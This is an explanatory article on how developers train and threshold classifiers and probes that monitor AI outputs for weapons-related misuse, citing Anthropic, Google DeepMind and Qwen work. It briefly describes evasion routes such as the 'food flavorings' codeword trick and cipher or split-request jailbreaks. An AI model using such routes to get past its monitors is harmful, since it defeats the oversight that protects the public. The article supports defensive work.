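# Training classifiers that screen AI outputs for misuse, and how the training objective affects the choice of threshold

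## What does a misuse classifier do, and how are its errors counted?

A misuse classifier, or monitor, is a model that scores how likely a conversation with an AI system is to contain harmful help, such as instructions for a biological weapon or working code for a cyberattack. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all run such classifiers alongside their large language models. They also train the language models to refuse harmful requests, but jailbreaks, which are prompts written to bypass that training, succeed too often.

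Some misuse classifiers are guard models: separate language models that a developer has trained or prompted to label text as safe or unsafe. Others are activation probes, very small classifiers that take as input the monitored model's activations, the internal numbers it already computes while processing the text. A probe adds almost nothing to the cost of running the monitored model, whereas a guard model as capable as the monitored model could double it. Errors are counted in much the same way for both kinds. Each outputs a score (though a prompted guard model may give only a yes or no), and someone has to decide which scores are high enough to act on.

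### From prompt to action

Suppose a user asks an assistant how laboratories keep a virus stable in storage, and the assistant answers. The prompt and the answer together make up one exchange. The classifier processes the exchange and computes a logit $z$, which can take any value, positive or negative. The sigmoid function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes the logit into a score between 0 and 1, so that a logit of 0 becomes 0.5 and a logit of −3 becomes about 0.05. The developer has already picked a threshold $\tau$ and flags the exchange if the score exceeds it. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe the probes that Google DeepMind developed for its Gemini models, and their decision rule amounts to

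$$\text{flag} = \mathbb{1}\{\sigma(z) > \tau\},$$

where the right-hand side equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. This step throws information away. With a threshold of 0.5, scores of 0.51 and 0.99 lead to exactly the same action.

That action varies a good deal between products, and it largely settles how many false alarms a developer can put up with.

Refusal is the harshest of these responses. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's first system of this type. Its classifier scores the answer at every token (a word or piece of a word) and cuts the answer off once the score passes the threshold. A false alarm leaves a user who asked an innocent question with part of an answer or none, so the paper makes a low rate of false alarms a condition of deployment.

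Rerouting a flagged request is milder than blocking it, because a weaker model still answers. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Claude Opus 5.5 hands flagged biology requests to the less capable Opus 5, while the system blocks attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning outright. A false positive on a biology question therefore gives the user a somewhat worse answer. That is annoying but tolerable, even when the classifier is as oversensitive as the one that downgraded the question "What is protein?" at the launch of Claude Fable 5, as described in Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Billing also depends on the error rate. When a classifier stops a request before any output appears, Anthropic charges for it only in the categories where its false positive rates are lowest.

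A flag can also just trigger a second check, in which case a false alarm does little harm. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) built a cascade for Anthropic in which a probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a fine-tuned guard model. They ran it on real traffic for a month in shadow mode, so that it scored exchanges without interfering. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%, so more than 99% of the probe's alarms would have used only some extra computing time. The cascade that Kramár and colleagues tested has two thresholds on the probe's score. A prompt passes if it scores below the lower threshold, is flagged at once if it scores above the upper one, and goes to a language model only if it scores in between.

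When people review the flagged exchanges, their time is limited, so the number of flags matters more than the rate. OpenAI's 2025 system card for ChatGPT agent describes automated systems and biothreat experts that look for users trying to build a biological threat and can ban them or, in extreme cases, notify the police. If a reviewer checks 200 exchanges a day (an invented figure), a 0.1% false alarm rate on a million benign exchanges produces 1,000 false alarms, which take five working days to review. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test set for monitors built from language models, gives the risk of overwhelming human oversight as one reason to keep false alarms rare.

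The same flag can disrupt some users more than others. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a related kind of monitor that looks for unauthorised actions by the model itself. When it pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but for API customers the task stops.

### What the classifier reads

The probes of Kramár and colleagues use only the prompt, so the system can act before the model starts to answer, but the classifier cannot take into account what the model would have answered. This makes it unclear how to count a flag when the model would have refused anyway. The problem affects monitors generally. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), which tests monitors of AI agents, found that they flag a large share of users whose harmful request the agent was about to decline. Those flags are correct if "harmful" describes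 what the user asked for, but they are false alarms if it describes the help the user received. False alarms interrupt people or take up a reviewer's time without improving safety.

Sharma and colleagues paired a classifier that reads only the prompt with another that reads only the answer. Attackers could exploit this setup because neither classifier reads the two together. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the example of attackers who got a model to refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings". The answer looks harmless by itself because only the prompt reveals what the term stands for.

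An exchange classifier closes that gap by reading the prompt and using it to interpret the answer as the model writes it. Cunningham and colleagues paid people to try to break both designs. They counted 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts against the older pair of classifiers and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, which is about half the rate. The exchange classifier needed about 50% more computing. The argument for reading the prompt and answer together seems sound, but these counts are weak evidence for it. If the two designs were equally vulnerable, two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities would still fall to the exchange classifier by chance about a quarter of the time.

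In current products, the "prompt" can include much more than what the user typed. Anthropic's checks on Opus 5 and 5.5 cover files, web search results and the model's memory of earlier conversations, so a document written by someone else can trigger a flag. OpenAI's monitor for ChatGPT agent also scans the agent's calls to external tools.

### Four outcomes and the measures built on them

Counting a classifier's errors requires first deciding which exchanges are harmful, which is partly a policy choice. In its account of Claude Fable 5's cyber safeguards, Anthropic sorts requests into prohibited uses such as ransomware, high-risk dual use such as penetration testing (breaking into a system at its owner's request), low-risk dual use such as scanning publicly accessible systems, and benign uses such as debugging. For now, Anthropic intends to block penetration testing as well as prohibited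 uses, because its classifiers cannot establish who has permission. If the classifier blocks a security consultant who has a signed contract, that counts as a correct flag under Anthropic's definition but a false alarm under the consultant's.

Once the labels are fixed, each decision has one of four outcomes:

| | Classifier flags it | Classifier lets it pass |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful exchange** | true positive (TP) | false negative (FN) |
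| **Benign exchange** | false positive (FP) | true negative (TN) |

Recall is the share of harmful exchanges that the classifier flags:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}.$$

One minus recall is the false negative rate, which *AutoMonitor-Bench* calls the miss rate. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign exchanges that the classifier flags:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN}.$$

Precision starts from the flags and asks how many of them are right:

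$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}.$$

People often confuse the false positive rate with the share of flags that are wrong. A false positive rate of 0.1% means that the classifier flags 0.1% of benign exchanges. Because benign exchanges vastly outnumber harmful ones, most flags can still be wrong at that rate.

F1 combines precision and recall at one threshold into a single number, their harmonic mean:

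$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}.$$

The harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of precision and recall, so a classifier cannot get a good F1 by flagging everything. But F1 also gives false positives and false negatives equal weight, as the second form of the formula shows, so a missed weapons recipe counts as no worse than a wrongly flagged homework question.

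The flag rate is the share of all traffic that the classifier flags, correctly or not. Developers like to report it because it needs no labels, but it is easy to mistake for the FPR. Cunningham and colleagues define their 0.05% as the proportion of queries refused, while Anthropic's summary of the work describes it as a refusal rate on harmless queries. The two rates are nearly equal when harmful traffic is very rare, but can differ widely otherwise.

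All of these measures are calculated at a single threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful outputs but also flags more harmless ones. Each threshold gives a pair of error rates, called an operating point. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the operating points for all thresholds, with the FPR on the horizontal axis and recall on the vertical. The precision-recall curve uses the same thresholds but plots precision against recall.

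A developer usually needs one point on these curves. "Precision at fixed recall" is the share of flags that are correct when the threshold is set to catch a chosen share of the harm. OpenAI set a threshold this way for the first stage of its biology safeguards on ChatGPT agent, a fast classifier that only recognises biology-related content. The company chose a threshold that gave at least 0.95 recall on data resembling real traffic, which resulted in a recall of 0.960, a precision of 0.737 and an F1 of 0.834. About one flag in four was wrong. That is acceptable here because a flag only sends the conversation to a second model, but it would be a poor basis for refusing anyone.

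### One classifier, two base rates

Suppose a classifier screens a million exchanges at a threshold that gives a recall of 90% and an FPR of 0.1%. The share of its flags that are correct then depends on the base rate, which is the share of traffic that is harmful.

| | 1 harmful exchange in 10,000 | 1 harmful exchange in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful exchanges | 100 | 10,000 |
| Correctly flagged | 90 | 9,000 |
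| Missed | 10 | 1,000 |
| Wrongly flagged | about 1,000 | 990 |
| Precision | about 8% | about 90% |
| F1 | about 0.15 | about 0.90 |
| Flag rate | 0.11% | 1.0% |

The classifier and the threshold are identical in both columns. So is the ROC curve, since recall depends only on the harmful exchanges and the FPR only on the benign ones. But in the first column eleven innocent users get a flag for every guilty one, and in the second column it is the other way round, nine guilty for every innocent. With $\pi$ for the base rate, the general rule is

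$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{FPR}} \times \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

The first factor on the right depends on the classifier and its threshold, and here it equals 900. The second depends on how common harmful exchanges are. If one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, this classifier would have to cut its FPR from 0.1% to about 0.009%, while keeping its 90% recall, to get even half its flags right.

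The realistic base rate depends on the type of harm. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) relies on work from 2023 and 2024 to assume that 8% of queries in real use are malicious, and reports precision at that rate. At 8%, the classifier in the example would have a precision of about 99%. But this figure covers malicious queries of every kind. The share must be much smaller for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the domain of Cunningham and colleagues. If their system catches 90% of harmful exchanges and refuses only 0.05% of all traffic, then at most one exchange in about 1,800 is harmful.

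Real detectors can perform far worse than the invented one. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested a detector with an area under the ROC curve of 0.879, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. With attacks at 2% of the traffic and a threshold aimed at 80% recall, its precision was 0.076, or about 12 false alerts for each true one. If attacks were 0.1% of the traffic, its precision would be 0.004. These figures imply that the detector is only about four times as likely to flag a hijacked agent as a harmless one, compared with 900 times for the invented detector.

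Precision also depends on the kind of benign traffic. At the same 2%, that detector's precision was 0.117 when all the benign cases were ordinary and 0.039 when all of them were hard negatives, which are benign cases that are easy to mistake for attacks. An FPR is an average over some mix of benign traffic, so it changes with the mix. Kramár and colleagues therefore measure it separately for ordinary benign prompts, hard negatives and long random conversations.

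It is hard to say whether a classifier should be trained to produce good probabilities, with the threshold chosen afterwards, or to do well on the measure used in deployment. The standard training loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. It encourages scores that work as probabilities, and the developer sets the threshold later, once they know the base rate and what will happen when an output is flagged. A metric-targeted loss instead approximates the deployment measure, F1 or precision at a fixed recall, during training. This seems more direct, but precision and F1 can't be calculated without assuming a base rate.

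## How are misuse classifiers trained?

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Alibaba's Qwen team have all described how they train misuse classifiers. All three use some form of cross-entropy, and they differ much more in where they get their training examples. The choice of examples also affects the choice of threshold, because the examples largely determine what a score of 0.5 means.

### From written rules to a trained classifier

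Developers need many examples to train a classifier, but real conversations about weapons are rare, so Sharma and colleagues had language models write the examples. Their pipeline starts from a "constitution", a list of plain-English rules for what the classifier should block and what it should allow.

In the constitution for chemical weapons, the forbidden side covers acquiring, producing and weaponising the chemicals that the Chemical Weapons Convention controls most tightly. The permitted side is much longer and includes ordinary chemistry, such as baking, batteries and school experiments, as well as everyday topics unrelated to chemistry. It also includes crimes such as forging an ID or hacking into a hospital, because this classifier screens only for chemical weapons and something else has to catch those crimes. A few permitted topics, such as purifying natural gas, share vocabulary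 with the forbidden ones.

Next, a "helpful-only" model, which Anthropic has trained to be helpful but not to refuse, writes questions that cover the rules, then writes both harmful and harmless answers to them. Developers tell the model which kind of answer to write, so they know the label in advance and nobody has to read the text. But even a helpful-only model sometimes refuses, and a refusal labeled "harmful" would teach the classifier to block refusals, so another language model filters these out.

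The pipeline then creates more examples by translating or paraphrasing the existing ones, varying the system prompt (the standing instructions an assistant gets before a conversation) or wrapping them in known jailbreak techniques, sometimes several at a time. These changes preserve the meaning, so each copy keeps its label. More kinds of transformation generally made the classifiers more robust, as did more training data and larger models. Sharma and colleagues also mixed in a pool of ordinary harmless conversations collected from contractors rather than from Anthropic's customers.

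The last step is to fine-tune an existing language model, which means training it further on the new examples. The best starting point was Claude 3.5 Haiku after pretraining but before Anthropic trained it to be an assistant. Starting from the finished assistant gave worse classifiers. Sharma and colleagues suspect that assistant training already shapes what a model treats as harmful, so it might treat all talk of explosives as dangerous when the rules forbid only chemical weapons.

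If the finished classifier blocks too many questions on a harmless topic, the developers can add that topic to the permitted rules, generate new examples and retrain. Such refinement seems to matter a great deal. The first prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. An improved version, trained for the same original purpose, had a false positive rate of about 1.7% there and was harder to jailbreak. It had a longer list of permitted topics, but it also had more data, more transformations and new thresholds, so it's unclear how much each change contributed.

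### What the exchange classifier changed

Cunningham and colleagues made their exchange classifier by running their prompt classifier on the whole exchange, with no special training. They had fine-tuned the prompt classifier from Claude Haiku 3.5 on synthetic examples of the same type. The exchange classifier scores the prompt first, then rescores the conversation after each new batch of tokens in the answer. Caching stores the computation for text the classifier has already processed, so it doesn't have to start again with each batch.

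A prompt classifier probably works on answers because it has been trained to judge whole dialogues. Sharma and colleagues, for example, wrapped each input to their own prompt classifier in instructions to judge whether any turn by the user or the assistant, including an unfinished answer, contains or requests harmful information. A classifier trained this way has already learnt to use earlier turns to interpret later ones.

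The prompt classifier had also learnt to block attempts to set up a cipher with the assistant. This helps against attackers who scatter a harmful request through harmless text. Cunningham and colleagues observed that the assistant often has to reassemble the pieces in its answer, and the result looks a lot like the ciphers in the training data.

### Binary cross-entropy and its gradient

With $y$ for the label (1 for harmful, 0 for benign) and $p = \sigma(z)$ for the score, the binary cross-entropy is

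$$\mathcal{L}(y, p) = -\,y \ln p \;-\; (1-y)\ln(1-p).$$

Only one of the two terms is nonzero for each exchange. A harmful exchange with a score of 0.9 has a loss of $-\ln 0.9 \approx 0.11$, and one with a score of 0.01 has a loss of about 4.6.

Training changes the classifier's parameters in small steps that reduce this loss, and the gradient gives the size and direction of each step. Differentiating the loss with respect to $p$ gives $(p-y)/\big(p(1-p)\big)$. The slope of the sigmoid is $p(1-p)$, so the two factors cancel and leave

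$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z} = p - y.$$

Training therefore pushes the logit of a benign exchange scored 0.9 down with a gradient of size 0.9, and pushes the logit of a harmful exchange with the same score up with a gradient of size 0.1. The threshold doesn't appear in this formula. Benign exchanges scored 0.79 and 0.81 affect training almost equally, even if the developer later sets the threshold at 0.8 and only the second causes a false alarm.

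If a classifier cannot distinguish between $n$ exchanges, it gives them all the same score $p$. If $k$ of them are labelled "harmful", the gradients of their cross-entropy losses with respect to the logit add up to $np - k$, which is zero when $p = k/n$. Training with cross-entropy therefore moves the group's score towards the fraction of its exchanges that are labelled harmful in the training data. This explains most of the effect that the choice of data has on the threshold.

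### Guard models that write the verdict

One way to get a score is to have a language model write the verdict as its next word. According to *Opir* (2026), a paper on a family of small safety classifiers, Llama Guard pioneered this approach in 2023. For Llama Guard, Meta fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to answer "safe" or "unsafe" under a six-category policy. Training sets have grown since then. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for reasoning models, lists about 14,000 examples for the first Llama Guard, 1.19 million for Qwen3Guard and 2.8 million for YuFeng-XGuard, a 2026 guard that also explains its verdicts.

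The loss is the same cross-entropy that trains language models in general, with the label as the next token. To read off a score, one compares the probabilities of the two possible words:

$$s = \frac{P(\text{unsafe})}{P(\text{unsafe}) + P(\text{safe})} = \sigma(u_{\text{unsafe}} - u_{\text{safe}}),$$

where $u$ is the model's logit for each word. So the guard model does have a single logit $z$, namely the difference between two token logits. The training loss splits in the same way:

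$$-\ln P(\text{correct label}) = \mathcal{L}(y, s) - \ln\big(P(\text{safe}) + P(\text{unsafe})\big).$$

The second term only penalises the model for assigning probability to words other than the two labels. Once the model has learnt the format, this term is close to zero, leaving binary cross-entropy.

Many users never look at these probabilities. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a guard in three sizes, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, that writes one of three labels ("safe", "controversial" or "unsafe") and then names the type of harm. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic, extracts the label from this text by pattern matching and discards the probability. With two labels, choosing the more likely one is equivalent to setting the threshold at 0.5. Guards also format their verdicts differently, so *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) needed a separate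 adapter for every model in its comparison.

#### Writing the user's intent before the verdict

In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) changed what the guard model writes before the label. They picked 1,275 difficult prompts from WildGuardMix, an existing safety dataset, especially ones where the wording is a poor guide to the user's purpose. Annotators wrote one sentence about each user's aim and then labelled the prompt. In the simplest version, a model learned to write the intent followed by the label, with the same next-token loss as before. This clearly beat training on the label alone.

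Ferrao and colleagues got their best average result across five safety benchmarks with reinforcement learning. The model writes out its reasoning, an intent and a label, and its reward depends on all three. The reward is zero if the label is wrong, and otherwise it is higher for a more faithful account of the intent. The benchmarks are not entirely external, because two of them, ToxicChat and Aegis 2.0, also supplied the validation data that the researchers used to choose between versions of their models. They chose by F1, the deployment measure, so it influenced the result even where the loss was cross-entropy.

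Rewarding correct verdicts may improve F1, but it pushes the model's scores towards 0 or 1. Suppose that 60% of annotators would call an ambiguous prompt harmful, and the model writes "harmful" with probability $p$. Leaving aside the other parts of the reward, its average reward is $0.6p + 0.4(1-p)$, which is highest at $p = 1$. Cross-entropy loss would be lowest at $p = 0.6$. The reinforcement learning also penalises departures from the starting model, which reduces this effect, but the scores are still pushed towards the extremes, leaving the developer little room to adjust the classifier by changing the threshold.

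### Classification heads

Instead of reading the score from the words, a developer can attach a new output to the network. A classification head multiplies the network's last activations $h$ by a vector of weights and adds a constant, $z = w^\top h + b$. Training then adjusts the head and the language model together to reduce $\mathcal{L}(y, \sigma(z))$. Sharma and colleagues used a head of this type for their answer classifier and added the ordinary language-modelling loss:

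$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}(y, \sigma(z)) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{next token}}.$$

The second term keeps the network good at predicting text, which helps to prevent overfitting, and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts. (Their actual loss adds up the first term over every partial answer.)

Sharma and colleagues also trained both kinds of classifier on prompts and on answers. Writing the verdict worked better than using a head on both tasks, especially for prompts. They suggest that a head starts with new weights that can overfit, whereas a written verdict draws on what the model learnt in pretraining, and the instructions in the prompt explain the task. These reasons all sound plausible, but the experiment doesn't show how much each one contributed. Sharma and colleagues still chose a head for answers because it made it simpler to score an answer while the assistant is writing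 it. Qwen3Guard has a separate version with token-level classification for the same purpose.

### Activation probes

Training a probe leaves the language model itself unchanged. For a text of $n$ tokens with activations $x_1, \dots, x_n$ at some layer, the simplest probe in the comparison by Kramár and colleagues computes

$$z = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^\top x_j + b$$

and minimises the sum of $\mathcal{L}(y, \sigma(z))$ over the training set. By the chain rule, the gradient for the weights $w$ is $(p-y)$ times the average activation. The developers can therefore compute the activations once, store them and pass over the whole training set a thousand times, as Kramár and colleagues did with activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash.

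Cunningham and colleagues trained a probe on the combined activations from all layers of Claude Sonnet 4, which worked better than using fewer layers. Using more than about a quarter of their training data didn't improve the results. They estimate that a probe like this for a model the size of Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate guard model with 4 billion parameters needs around 8 billion, or about 21,000 times as many.

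On a fixed set of jailbreaks, the probe did almost as well as a guard that they had fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. It flagged more benign scientific requests, however, even though both classifiers had thresholds that refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. The probe and the guard also tended to make different mistakes, so Anthropic's production system combines their logits for suspicious exchanges:

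$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{guard}}.$$

The result is a score on a new scale, so it needs its own threshold, as do the scores from activation-based methods in general. *PGuard* (2026), a guard that also uses the protected model's activations, sets its thresholds on held-out validation data. Two rival methods in its comparison, HiddenDetect and NExT-Guard, had no official settings and needed calibration before they could classify anything.

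### Prompted guard models

Developers can also skip task-specific training and instead describe the task to a capable language model. Kramár and colleagues did this with three Gemini models. They appended the text to a fixed prompt and parsed the reply, which contained a decision but no score. Eight alternative prompts brought no significant improvement.

OpenAI built gpt-oss-safeguard to reason about whether a text violates a policy that a developer writes. The version that Mozilla.ai documents in *gpt-oss-safeguard* adds an instruction to end the reply with VIOLATION or SAFE. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) compares the two sizes of the model on an internal test in which an answer counts only if it is right under several policies at once. The larger model scored 46.3%, against 32.5% for the general-purpose model OpenAI made it from and 52.2% for OpenAI's internal equivalent.

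According to the same report, classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, which is also slow. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* therefore recommends the model for nuanced domains, for developers who lack the examples to train a classifier, and for cases where a good explanation matters more than speed. In a comparison by Sharma and colleagues, a fine-tuned Claude 3.5 Haiku likewise outperformed the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was only prompted.

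The bigger drawback for choosing a threshold is that a verdict can't be tuned. A developer who wants fewer false alarms has to rewrite the policy and hope that the model becomes only slightly more lenient. The developer could instead read the probability of the word VIOLATION, if the software exposes it, but the verdict is usually already determined by the end of a long chain of reasoning, so the probability may be close to 0 or 1. Running the model ten times and counting the VIOLATION verdicts would give a coarse score, but it would take ten times as much compute.

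### How the training data move the threshold

#### The harmful share

Harmful exchanges often make up about half of a training set, a far larger share than in real traffic. A group of ambiguous exchanges gets a score of 0.5 if half of them are labeled harmful. If the developer doubles the number of benign examples in the training set, the group contains two benign examples for each harmful one, and its score falls to about 0.33, a drop of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ in the logit. A developer who has the scores can undo this by moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.33. But if the classifier only gives a verdict, the threshold stays at 0.5 and the exchanges that used to be borderline now pass.

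The Qwen Team observed this in preliminary experiments. Compared with an even mix, twice as many safe examples made the model more permissive, and some borderline cases switched from unsafe to safe. They then put the effect to use. They split the training data in half and trained two models on each half, one with extra safe examples and one with extra unsafe ones. Both models labelled the other half of the data, and wherever they disagreed, the exchange became "controversial". (The report gives the name "strict" to the model with extra safe examples, which contradicts its own observation. The two names are probably the wrong way round, but this makes no difference to where the models disagree.)

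The result is a guard with two operating points. In strict mode "controversial" counts as unsafe, and in loose mode it counts as safe. The Qwen Team trained the version with 4 billion parameters with and without the third label, and these are its F1 scores, in per cent, on four sets of prompts:

| Benchmark | Two labels only | Three labels, strict | Three labels, loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 71.1 | 66.2 | 80.9 |
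| OpenAI Moderation | 70.2 | 67.9 | 80.2 |
| Aegis | 86.1 | 90.9 | 75.3 |
| WildGuardTest | 87.7 | 88.5 | 84.5 |

Switching modes changes F1 by about 15 points on both ToxicChat and Aegis, but in opposite directions. The people who labelled these benchmarks used different boundaries between safe and unsafe, so no single setting works well for all of them.

Choosing the better mode for each benchmark also inflates the headline result. The Qwen Team reports an average F1 of 90.0 on English prompts for its largest model this way, but someone who deploys the guard has to pick a mode without seeing the correct labels. With either mode fixed, the average is about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard, an older guard in the same comparison. PolyGuard might also improve if someone tuned its threshold for each benchmark.

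#### Hard negatives

A security engineer's question about an attack they need to stop is a typical hard negative. Such examples are valuable in training because a benign exchange with a score of 0.9 produces as large a gradient on the logit as 90 benign exchanges with scores of 0.01 combined. Once a classifier has learnt that cake recipes are harmless, another thousand of them will teach it very little.

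The Qwen Team generated pairs of prompts with similar wording, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake". This stops the guard from treating the word "make" as a warning sign, but the cake prompt is easy to recognize as harmless. The permitted rules in Anthropic's constitution provide harder cases, because they cover ordinary chemistry. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers with and without the examples from these rules, keeping the pool of ordinary conversations in both. Including the examples improved robustness to jailbreaks by over 40%.

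Harmless examples help a classifier catch harmful requests by teaching it to give innocent questions low scores, which allows a lower threshold. If innocent chemistry questions get high scores, the developer has to raise the threshold to keep false alarms down, and the classifier then misses more harmful exchanges. Sharma and colleagues removed different groups of permitted topics in turn, and every removal made the classifiers worse, including the removal of crimes unrelated to chemistry.

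The finished classifiers still wrongly flagged some hard negatives. They flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26% of those in GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions. Larger classifiers did better on these at the same level of robustness, so the errors seem to come partly from the classifiers' limited ability in chemistry.

Hard negatives can also be too hard to be useful. Sharma and colleagues added examples from automated red-teaming, in which a language model invents new attacks, to the prototype's training data, and these helped. They left such examples out of the later chemical-weapons classifiers because the supposedly benign ones were so close to the forbidden topics that they made the training data noisier.

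#### Noisy labels

Suppose that a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all labels is wrong at random. A group of exchanges of which a share $q$ is truly harmful then gets the label "harmful" with frequency

$$\varepsilon + (1 - 2\varepsilon)\,q,$$

and cross-entropy pulls the score there. With 10% of the labels wrong, even the most blatant weapons request should get a score of only 0.9, and the most innocent question should get 0.1. The ranking of the exchanges is intact, so a suitable threshold still works. But a threshold of 0.95 that someone carried over from a cleaner dataset would flag nothing.

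Real labelling errors cluster around the borderline, where the threshold has to separate one case from another, which makes them worse than random errors. Ferrao and colleagues chose borderline prompts, which an earlier classifier had scored between 0.35 and 0.65. Their annotators agreed with the dataset's original labels on only 72% of these prompts. They didn't agree especially well with each other either, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of this noise must therefore be honest disagreement about what counts as harmful, which more careful labelling can't remove unless the policy becomes clearer.

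The Qwen Team tried to clean their labels with a larger model. They again split the data in half, trained Qwen3-32B on one half and used it to correct the labels in the other. Training on the corrected labels raised the average F1 on English prompts by 0.47 points in strict mode and 1.10 in loose mode. The strict gain came entirely from ToxicChat, where F1 rose by 3.3 points. The gains and losses on the other six benchmarks cancelled out exactly.

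#### Soft labels

A small classifier can also learn from a larger classifier's uncertainty. Each training example gets the larger classifier's score $q$ as a soft label instead of a hard label of 0 or 1, and the small classifier learns to reproduce it. The loss keeps its form, with $q$ in place of $y$, and the gradient becomes $p - q$. If the larger classifier considers an exchange 70% likely to be harmful, training pushes the small classifier's score toward 0.7 rather than 0 or 1. The small classifier also learns the larger one's mistakes, including any oversensitivity to particular topics.

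Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on soft labels from a guard model fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4. They mention in a footnote, without giving numbers, that the hard labels from the synthetic pipeline led to similar performance. That isn't too surprising for a linear probe. If the soft labels are accurate, hard labels carry the same information with random noise added, and because the probe has few parameters, it averages out much of that noise over a large training set.

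## How does a classifier learn to judge an answer that is still being written?

Chat assistants show their answers as they write them, so a classifier that waits for the last token may act after the user has read the whole answer. The developer could hold the answer back until it is complete, but the user would have to wait. A streaming classifier instead scores the exchange after every token, and a single score above the threshold stops the answer.

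A classifier that screens an answer as it is being written has to judge it at every token, but the training labels apply to whole exchanges. A 1,000-token answer therefore comes with one label for 1,000 decisions, and that label doesn't show where the harm begins.

### Why a harmless opening gets a score of 0.5

The simplest solution is to give every token the label of the whole exchange. With $z_j$ for the logit after token $j$ and $n$ for the number of tokens, the loss that Sharma and colleagues started from is

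$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathcal{L}\big(y, \sigma(z_j)\big),$$

plus the language-modelling term.

Suppose two training exchanges share an opening of 100 tokens about laboratory safety. One then turns into instructions for making a nerve agent, and the other into advice on waste disposal. The classifier has to give the shared opening the same scores in both exchanges. Only one exchange is labelled "harmful", so cross-entropy pulls the scores throughout the opening towards 0.5, even though the opening contains nothing dangerous. Cunningham and colleagues use this argument to justify a different loss.

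A score of 0.5 correctly forecasts how exchanges with this opening end in the training data, but it is too high for real traffic, where almost everyone who asks about laboratory safety goes on to something innocent. Developers also want to stop an answer because of what it contains, which a forecast doesn't measure. They could set the threshold well above 0.5, but training would still have used some of the classifier's limited capacity to raise the scores of harmless openings. This is a real drawback for a linear probe, which has a single set of weights for every position.

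### Training on the highest score so far

Sharma and colleagues brought the loss closer to the way the system uses the scores. Once the system has stopped an answer, it can't change its mind, so only the highest score so far matters. Their cumulative-maximum loss replaces the score at token $j$ with

$$p_j = \max_{i \le j} \sigma(z_i).$$

A brief spike in a benign exchange now raises the loss at every later token as well. This partly solves the problem of the shared opening. Suppose the opening has $P$ tokens and a constant score $p$, the benign exchange continues for another $R$ tokens with lower scores, and the harmful exchange continues with higher ones. The harmful exchange pushes $p$ up at $P$ positions, while the benign one pushes it down at all $P + R$, because the opening still holds the highest score. The loss is lowest at

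$$p = \frac{P}{2P + R}.$$

With an opening of 100 tokens and a benign continuation of 300, that is 0.2 rather than 0.5.

The cumulative maximum improved performance, but it can make training unstable because the gradient at each position reaches only the token with the highest score. Sharma and colleagues therefore phased it in gradually, using

$$p_j = (1-\omega)\,\sigma(z_j) + \omega \max_{i \le j} \sigma(z_i).$$

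In the annealed version of the loss, the weight $\omega$ starts at 0, which gives the ordinary loss, and rises steadily to 1 over the first three quarters of training.

### The softmax-weighted loss

For their probe, Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to the ordinary loss. First, they average the logits over a sliding window of 16 tokens:

$$\bar z_j = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{j-k}.$$

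If one token has a logit of 10 and its 15 neighbours each have a logit of −4, the average is about −3.1 and the score is 0.04. Without the averaging, that one token would have a score of almost 1 and stop the answer. Five such tokens in the same window would raise the score to 0.59.

Second, they weight the cross-entropy at each position by a softmax of the averaged logits, which turns the logits into positive weights that add up to 1:

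$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{probe}} = \sum_{j=16}^{n} \alpha_j\, \mathcal{L}\big(y, \sigma(\bar z_j)\big), \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{e^{\bar z_j/\kappa}}{\sum_{i=16}^{n} e^{\bar z_i/\kappa}}.$$

The sum starts at the first full window. For texts shorter than 16 tokens, the probe averages all the tokens and makes one prediction. The temperature $\kappa$ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the highest logits. A very small $\kappa$ leaves only the maximum, and a very large one weights all positions equally. Cunningham and colleagues set it to 1.

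Here are the weights for an invented exchange with five averaged logits, along with the cross-entropy at each position for both possible labels:

| Averaged logit | Weight | Loss if harmful | Loss if benign |
|---|---|---|---|
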